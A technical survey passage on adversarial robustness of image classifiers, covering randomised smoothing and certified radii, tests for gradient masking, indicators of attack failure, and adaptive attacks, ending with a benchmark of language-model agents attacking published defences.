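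Fort then ran an adaptive attack, with perturbations of at most 8/255, on a stronger network than the demonstration version that Zhang and the others had attacked. In preliminary results, the network kept an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The original paper had reported 46.29% for one network with CrossMax, or 30.08% by the stricter count. So even the inventor's own attack found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed, which supports the view that the defence masks gradients but doesn't prove it.

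Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. At a lecture, the audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered picture of a house showed a road, and that one of the sea showed a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two pictures and the audience chose from a short list of classes. If the defence still keeps more than 20% accuracy against other attackers, its robustness is real and close to the 21.44% that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 keeps on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

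## Gaussian noise with majority voting and a proof of robustness

Most defences that randomise the input depend on misleading the attacker, but noise at test time can also support a mathematical proof. Researchers call this method randomised smoothing. The designer trains a network f on images with Gaussian noise, as in Gaussian augmentation. At test time the defence adds fresh noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common answer. This gives a new classifier, g:

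$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to x shifts the distribution of its noisy copies slightly, so each class's share of the vote can change only by a limited amount.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, first turned this idea into a guarantee that worked on ImageNet. Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can affect a published result, and they treated pixels as the records. If the noise meets the privacy condition with parameters β and γ, the average score s of every class satisfies

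$$s(x) \le e^{\beta}\, s(x+\delta) + \gamma$$

for every permitted change δ. A class with a large enough lead therefore keeps it. The resulting guarantee was valid but much weaker than it could have been. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues' theorem states that g returns the same class for every change with an ℓ2 length below

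$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the top class wins 99% of draws, which leaves at most 1% for any other class. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.125 × 4.652, or about 0.58. With the same numbers, the formula from Lecuyer and colleagues gives 0.14.

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues look for the network that would be easiest to fool. Take two classes and an attacker who moves the image by δ. The defender knows only that f gives class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, those are the copies that become rarest after the move. How much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ, so the worst network has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For class A to have a share of exactly p_A, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The attack brings the centre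 of the cloud closer to the boundary by the length of δ, which leaves class A with a share of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Every other network with the same p_A keeps at least this share. The share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 63% of the vote. With more classes, the same argument gives an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and R is the length at which that limit meets the lower limit on class A's share.

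For two classes, this is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary. The formula only estimates the distance for an ordinary network, but it gives a guaranteed minimum for the majority vote because a flat boundary is the worst case.

R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because for any change to the input longer than R, some network with the same probabilities would change its vote. A particular network may still be much more robust than R implies. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote stays the same however far the input moves, but whose certified radius is almost zero.

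### Estimating the vote from samples

p_A can't be calculated exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 99.9%. They assume that the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹ of the lower bound. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

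With σ = 0.25, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 98.9% and the radius is 0.57. If 99 of only 100 copies agree, the bound falls to 91.1% and the radius to 0.34. Even when all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95.

Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer samples than certifying one. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 noisy copies gave the right label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker's change just inside the radius may make the vote so close that the classifier often abstains.

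### Why masked gradients cannot inflate the guarantee

Certification depends only on how often f gives each answer, so it involves no attack and no gradient. The theorem holds for any f, even one that is not differentiable. Two networks that give the same answers have the same radius, even if one masks its gradients.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on true robustness, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. Cohen and colleagues also calculated a corrected figure that allows for false certificates across the test set, and the difference was negligible.

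The guarantee covers the voting classifier g, not the network f. Suppose f is wrong in a tiny region around x and right everywhere else nearby. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, so almost no noisy copies land in that region. The vote is then correct with a large certified radius, although f alone misclassifies the unaltered image. A designer who certifies g but uses f alone to save time has no guarantee.

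### Why the network needs noise in training

An ordinary network rarely gives useful radii, because it has never trained on such noisy images and its answers to them vary. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when networks are trained without noise. Cohen and colleagues got the best results when the noise in training matched the noise in the vote. Too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

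Zantedeschi and colleagues had used the same training objective. It gave little protection on its own, but majority voting requires only high accuracy on noisy copies of the input.

Choosing σ involves a trade-off, as the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show. The column for radius 0 gives accuracy on unaltered images.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
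| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.8σ and do not mean that the classifiers have no robustness at those radii.

### Adversarial training of the voting classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier g instead of on noise alone. Their attack maximises a loss equal to −log of the average of p_j, where p_j is the probability the network assigns to the correct class on noisy copy j. Cohen and colleagues' attack had maximised the average of −log p_j.

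The difference matters when the copies disagree. If two copies assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the average of −log p_j is 4.7. If both assign it 0.3, the average is 1.2. Cohen and colleagues' attack would therefore select the first case, although the average probability is 45% there and only 30% in the second. An evaluator who relied on that attack could easily have overestimated the robustness of g.

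For each training image, Salman and colleagues run a few attack steps on the better loss, using one to eight noise samples, then train on noisy copies of the resulting adversarial example. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training of f, which leaves out the vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

This removes a problem that affected single-step training and thermometer encoding, where a weak training attack produced networks that only looked robust. Here a weak training attack can make the certified accuracy lower than it might have been, but cannot cause it to be overstated.

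### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes how to avoid retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser, trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of a pretrained one. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this gave a certified accuracy of 33%, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49%.

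Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. At step t, such a model has learned to restore images that were multiplied by √α_t and given noise of variance 1 − α_t. To match noise of standard deviation σ, Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2$$

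They multiply the noisy image by √α_t, use the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass, and classify the estimate. Running the full sequence of denoising steps made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

The method reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with no new training. Part of the gain over earlier work came from much larger models and extra training data. At radius 3.0, the method did worse than Salman and colleagues' networks.

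Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, offer an explanation for the weakness at large radii. If ν is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ν̂ is the model's estimate of it, the restored image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\nu - \hat{\nu})$$

The same estimation error therefore does more damage when σ is large. Their remedy is to search for noise that makes this error most harmful to the classifier, and to train the classifier on the restored images.

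The table compares certified accuracies at the best noise level for each radius. The figures for Lecuyer et al. and for Salman et al.'s ImageNet results come from Carlini et al.'s comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 2% | – | 16% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 43% | 22% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
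| Salman and colleagues | 58% | 38% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 56% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so chance could shift their 74% by about nine points either way. In their comparison, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fine-tuned classifier reached 68%, 49% and 22% at the three ImageNet radii. The new training therefore improved the result by six or seven images at each radius.

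Certified accuracy is still lower than the best accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained network in RobustBench is 84.97% accurate under attack, almost 20 points above the highest certified figure in the table. The gap may reflect both robustness that smoothing cannot prove and adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### A noise level for each image

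A single σ is too large for some images and too small for others. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) therefore use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The guarantee holds only if the chosen σ stays the same throughout the certified region, so they certify that choice as well and use the smaller of the two radii. They also verify their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program.

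On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In the same tests, Carlini and colleagues' method had 64.4% and 0% with a fixed σ of 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with a fixed σ of 1.0. Sun and colleagues' classifier covers both small and large radii, but at each of these two radii, a fixed σ suited to that radius did better.

### Small radii and the ℓ∞ norm

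An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet image. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change all n input values at once, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ budgets of up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.58 from the example covers a budget of about 2.7/255, while the usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples and the limit of 3.8σ, a radius that large requires a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to full brightness.

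Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible f must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √n for almost all pixels. They conclude that the noise overwhelms the image as n grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reports that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the guarantee depends on n in much the same way as it does with Gaussian noise.

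Higher resolution partly compensates, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius, since a classifier can first average each block of four pixels. But √n also doubles, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Larger images therefore need not weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee, although Blum and colleagues' conclusion might suggest that they do.

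### The cost of many evaluations

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Diffusion models add to this time. At the 825 images per second that Carlini and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, processing 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

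*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents an alternative with deterministic guarantees, criticises the amount of computation required and the remaining chance of a false certificate. It considers that chance unacceptable where security is critical. The amount of computation is a serious objection, but the chance of a false certificate is easy to reduce. In the example with 99,000 agreeing copies out of 100,000, lowering the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by only about 1%.

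Recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains another network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates its predictions so that the guarantee holds with high probability. Lin and colleagues approximate the network near each image by a linear function and calculate how noise would affect the network's outputs. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, even without noise in training, and give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. But if the network's derivatives at the clean image, which the linear approximation uses, are misleading, the calculated radius could be too large, an error that counting votes avoids.

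## Tests for gradient masking and their errors

When an attack fails, an evaluator has to judge whether the network is robust or has masked its gradients. Evaluators usually use the list of five warning signs from 2018. Any one of these signs is good evidence that the attack is not working properly, but their absence does not show that it is working. An attack can miss many adversarial examples and still outperform both FGSM and transferred examples, and succeed more often when larger perturbations are allowed.

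Athalye and colleagues offered the five signs only as common symptoms. But they also cited Mądry and colleagues' tests for all five in support of PGD training, which may have encouraged designers to treat the list as a test to pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe this use of the list as a trend, cite eight papers as examples, and give a counterexample.

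### A defence that passed all five checks

The counterexample comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise inside the network, both in training and at test time. In the standard version, each weight v becomes

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. The network learns α, the strength of the noise, together with its weights. Under ordinary training α shrinks almost to zero, so Rakin and colleagues combined the noise with PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-20 under seven steps of PGD rose from 39.14% to 45.94%.

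They then went through the list of warning signs, partly with a larger ResNet-18:

1. FGSM was weaker than PGD, leaving the ResNet-20 an accuracy of 54.48%.
2. Examples transferred from a PGD-trained network left about 75%, so this black-box attack was weak.
3. With a large enough budget, PGD reduced accuracy to zero.
4. They reported no random search. They argued that this sign matters only if gradient-based attacks fail, and that theirs succeeded once the budget was larger.
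5. A larger budget made PGD more successful.

The defence passed four checks by experiment and one more, for the fourth sign, only by argument. The argument is weak because the fourth sign concerns adversarial examples that the attack misses within the same perturbation limit.

Rakin and colleagues should have been more worried that switching the noise off at test time reduced accuracy under PGD to 31.45%, well below the 39.14% of the network trained without noise. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They considered whether the noise was only obstructing the attack, but rejected the idea because the defence had passed the five checks and still beat plain PGD training after 100 attack steps.

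Popovic and colleagues tested this with expectation over transformation (EOT). They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with Wong and colleagues' single-step method and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. The EOT attacks averaged the gradient over 25 random draws per step. The table gives accuracy at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
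|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| Noise in weights, one α per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise in layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 56.90% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add 4 to 12 points of accuracy. Under PGD with EOT, all three noisy networks did worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 noisy networks they trained, including six transformers on the full ImageNet, where the differences were smaller. The remaining accuracy came from adversarial training.

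They did not rerun the five checks on their own networks but relied on the pass that Rakin and colleagues had reported for CIFAR-10. So the networks that passed were not the same ones that failed, but the drop to 31.45% without noise makes it likely that the CIFAR-10 networks had the same problem.

The signs did not reveal the masking because they depend on comparing attacks with one another. In the second row of the table, the noise weakened FGSM by about 11 points and PGD by about 16, so both attacks were too weak, but PGD was still the stronger. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the list, but warn that this may not cover every case.

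### Measuring masking from the gradients

The warning signs give yes-or-no answers, and some of them require expensive attacks. Gomes looked for cheap measurements of how strongly a network masks its gradients, and tried five:

- FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the one that ten steps of PGD produce.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the perturbations after successive PGD steps. It is low if the attack keeps changing course.
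- Linearisation error is the relative error in predicting a logit at a perturbed image from its value and gradient at the original.
- Gradient length is the average ℓ2 length of the loss gradient.
- Boundary agreement is the cosine between the gradient of a logit difference at the image and the same gradient at the nearest point found on the decision boundary.

Gomes computed these measurements for 25 CIFAR-10 networks. Three were undefended, 11 used simple methods such as FGSM or PGD training, and 11 came from published defences. To decide which networks had masked gradients, Gomes used the warning signs and one other criterion, a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. Gomes classed six networks as masked: two trained on single-step examples at 16/255, one that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, one trained with clipped weight updates, and the feature scattering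 and adversarial interpolation networks. The table gives the range of each measurement, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 where one applies.

| Measurement | Undefended (3) | Masked (6) | Other defences (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.06–0.29 | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.04–0.17 | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 |
| Linearisation error | 3.9–5.4 | 2.0–11.3 | 0.1–1.1 |
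| Gradient length | 0.07–0.25 | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Boundary agreement | 0.34–0.78 | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 |

The top three measurements separate the masked networks from the other defences without overlap. Undefended networks score much like masked ones, so a suspicious value is evidence of masking only if the network has already resisted some attack. Gomes adds that the values depend on the network design, so an evaluator first needs a reference value from a robust network of the same design.

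The separation looks better than it is because the labels and the measurements are not independent. The labels were based largely on the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks, and FGSM–PGD similarity measures nearly the same thing. The gap is also an imperfect sign of masking, since one undefended network kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD, a wider gap than in either of the masked published defences. The similarity measure also uses PGD's perturbation as its reference, although PGD can itself fail. The 25 networks include no randomised defence of the kind that the five checks had missed.

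### Finding out why an attack failed

An evaluator can also examine the attack instead of the network. *Indicators of Attack Failure* describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with a test and a remedy for each.

| Failure | Test | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Approximate the faulty step in the backward pass |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average the gradient with EOT |
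| Discarded success | An earlier point fooled the network but the last one does not | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The example fools a stand-in network but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| Dead end | An attack without any limit fails | Change the loss function |

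For the unstable loss, the evaluator draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and computes

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at point i. This test would probably have flagged parametric noise injection, whose loss changes from one run to the next. The discarded successes are a plain programming error, which the researchers found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

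They applied the remedies to seven defences whose evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, and from 67% to 9% for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. None of the indicators triggered for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. The task was made easier by the choice of defences, because earlier papers had already worked out how to break most of them.

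The last test seems to give false alarms. It triggered on all six robust networks that the researchers took from recent papers. For five of them, an unlimited attack failed on two to five images out of ten, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. But Carmon and colleagues had trained one of the five with extra unlabelled images, and Gomes's unlimited PGD attack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. A failed unlimited attack therefore shows that the attack used needs improving, but not that the reported robustness is far too high. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of treating indicators that do not trigger as proof of robustness. It compares the indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that none remain.

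Imbalanced gradients, which made feature scattering look so robust, need a test of their own. Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance for the logit-difference loss, which combines raising the highest wrong logit with lowering the correct one. They consider only those input values for which the two aims pull in opposite directions, and sort them by which aim has the larger gradient. Within each group they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, giving r₁ and r₂, and take

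$$\text{imbalance} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

Suppose the gradients at one input value are 0.3 for raising the wrong logit and −0.1 for lowering the correct one, which sum to 0.2. At another input value they are −0.1 and 0.6, which sum to 0.5. The imbalance is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

A high ratio does not measure how much the robustness is overestimated, so Ma and colleagues still recommend running their attack, which starts by pursuing one aim at a time. Of 17 defences based on adversarial training, it lowered the accuracy of six by over two points more than the best previous single attack did. A quicker check is to run PGD on the highest wrong logit alone. If this strengthens the attack, as it did on all four highly imbalanced networks they tested this way, the gradients are probably imbalanced.

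### What the other checks can miss

A loss-surface plot covers only one or two of 3,072 directions, so the result depends on the evaluator's choice. Smooth plots along random directions had made logit squeezing look more robust than it was. Gomes instead plotted the loss along the gradient for many images. In masked networks the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, while in robust networks it rose slowly. Such a plot can show the bend that defeats FGSM, but not a local peak that PGD reaches after changing direction.

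Gradient-free attacks cannot be misled by a masked gradient, but they are inefficient and can stop at the same local peaks as gradient-based attacks. On Gomes's network with clipped weight updates, accuracy was 41% under SPSA, 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack. A small advantage for a gradient-free attack can also wrongly suggest masking. On a network trained with PGD at 16/255, accuracy was 36% under SPSA and 38% under PGD, though Gomes had no other reason to consider the network masked. RobustBench flags a network if Square Attack causes more errors than the gradient-based attacks do, but masking can be present even if it causes fewer.

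Transfer attacks exposed the masking in thermometer encoding, but their strength depends on the source network. Transfer between two adversarially trained networks is usually so weak that a white-box attack can lose much of its strength and still reduce accuracy more than the transfer attack does. Rakin and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under transfer, so their test could not have detected a loss of ten or fifteen points in the white-box attack's strength.

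AutoAttack catches many of these cases because it combines different attacks, but it misses others. *Indicators of Attack Failure* tested AutoAttack's two PGD variants separately. Defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy against the variant with the cross-entropy loss and 0% against the one with the logit-ratio loss. For a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the figures were 3% and 68%. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands both variants solves both problems, but does not help if the variants fail for the same reason. Neither variant averages over random draws, and k-winners-take-all, which has a very noisy loss surface, kept 35% and 28% accuracy against them, compared with 9% against the adapted attack. Against a defence with JPEG compression, neither variant could use the real gradient. Examples computed on the undefended network left accuracy at 51% and 70%, while an attack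 that approximated the compression reduced it to 1%.

### Two evaluations from 2026

Gonçalves and colleagues still rely on the warning signs to argue that A3, their module for rescaling activations, does not obfuscate gradients. They check for three of the five signs and find none of them. Accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps grows from 1 to 200 and as the perturbation budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack is the weakest part of AutoAttack.

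In other, more informative experiments, they tested the trained network with the module switched off, and trained another network with a fixed threshold in place of the module's smooth, randomised mask.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| A3 with a fixed threshold | 52.23% | 46.83% |
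| A3 as proposed | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds seven points under PGD but only about half a point under AutoAttack, so most of the gain measured under AutoAttack comes from training with the module and remains when it is switched off. The randomised mask similarly adds more than six points under PGD but less than half a point under AutoAttack. The most likely explanation is that the mask makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing many of them. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report an attack that averages over the mask's random draws, which would be the obvious next test if the mask is still randomised at test time.

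In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether the path of a PGD attack shows how robust a network is. Durgule trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one on clean images, one with PGD at ε = 0.1 and one with PGD at ε = 0.2, and recorded 20 attack steps on 3,000 images for each. The two PGD-trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

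The comparison does not support this, because Durgule recorded the losses at ε = 0.1. At that budget the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses.

A more useful result is the cosine similarity between successive gradients, a measure close to Gomes's PGD collinearity. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The low value suggests masking in the second network, yet that network had the higher accuracy under attack. Either low agreement can occur without masking, or PGD overestimated that network's robustness. Durgule ran no other kind of attack, so we cannot tell from this study which explanation is right.

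### Adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and conclude that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They also conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to the defence. *Indicators of Attack Failure* partly supports this, reporting that the choice of a new loss function or of a better stand-in for the defence could not be automated.

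Athalye and colleagues describe the procedure. The designer first fixes every detail of the defence and states a claim that others can test, with the accuracy, the budget and what the attacker knows. Only then does the evaluator build an attack that uses all of this knowledge. If the designer changes the defence in response, the evaluator has to attack the new version, just as a researcher should not keep adjusting a model to its test data. The evaluator should also run several attacks and combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does:

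$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of attacks, a(xᵢ) is the image that attack a produces, and the bracket equals 1 if the network f still gives the correct label. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but the robust accuracy is zero.

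Language-model agents may eventually take over some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked for images that fool it. The researchers could run the code from only 46 of 211 suitable papers. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises but on only 13% of 51 original implementations. The best agent on the originals reached 21%. Putting a published attack on the same defence into the model's context hardly helped, so the agents struggled largely to turn a known idea into a working attack on messy research code. These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can break today, because coding agents have improved so much since then.
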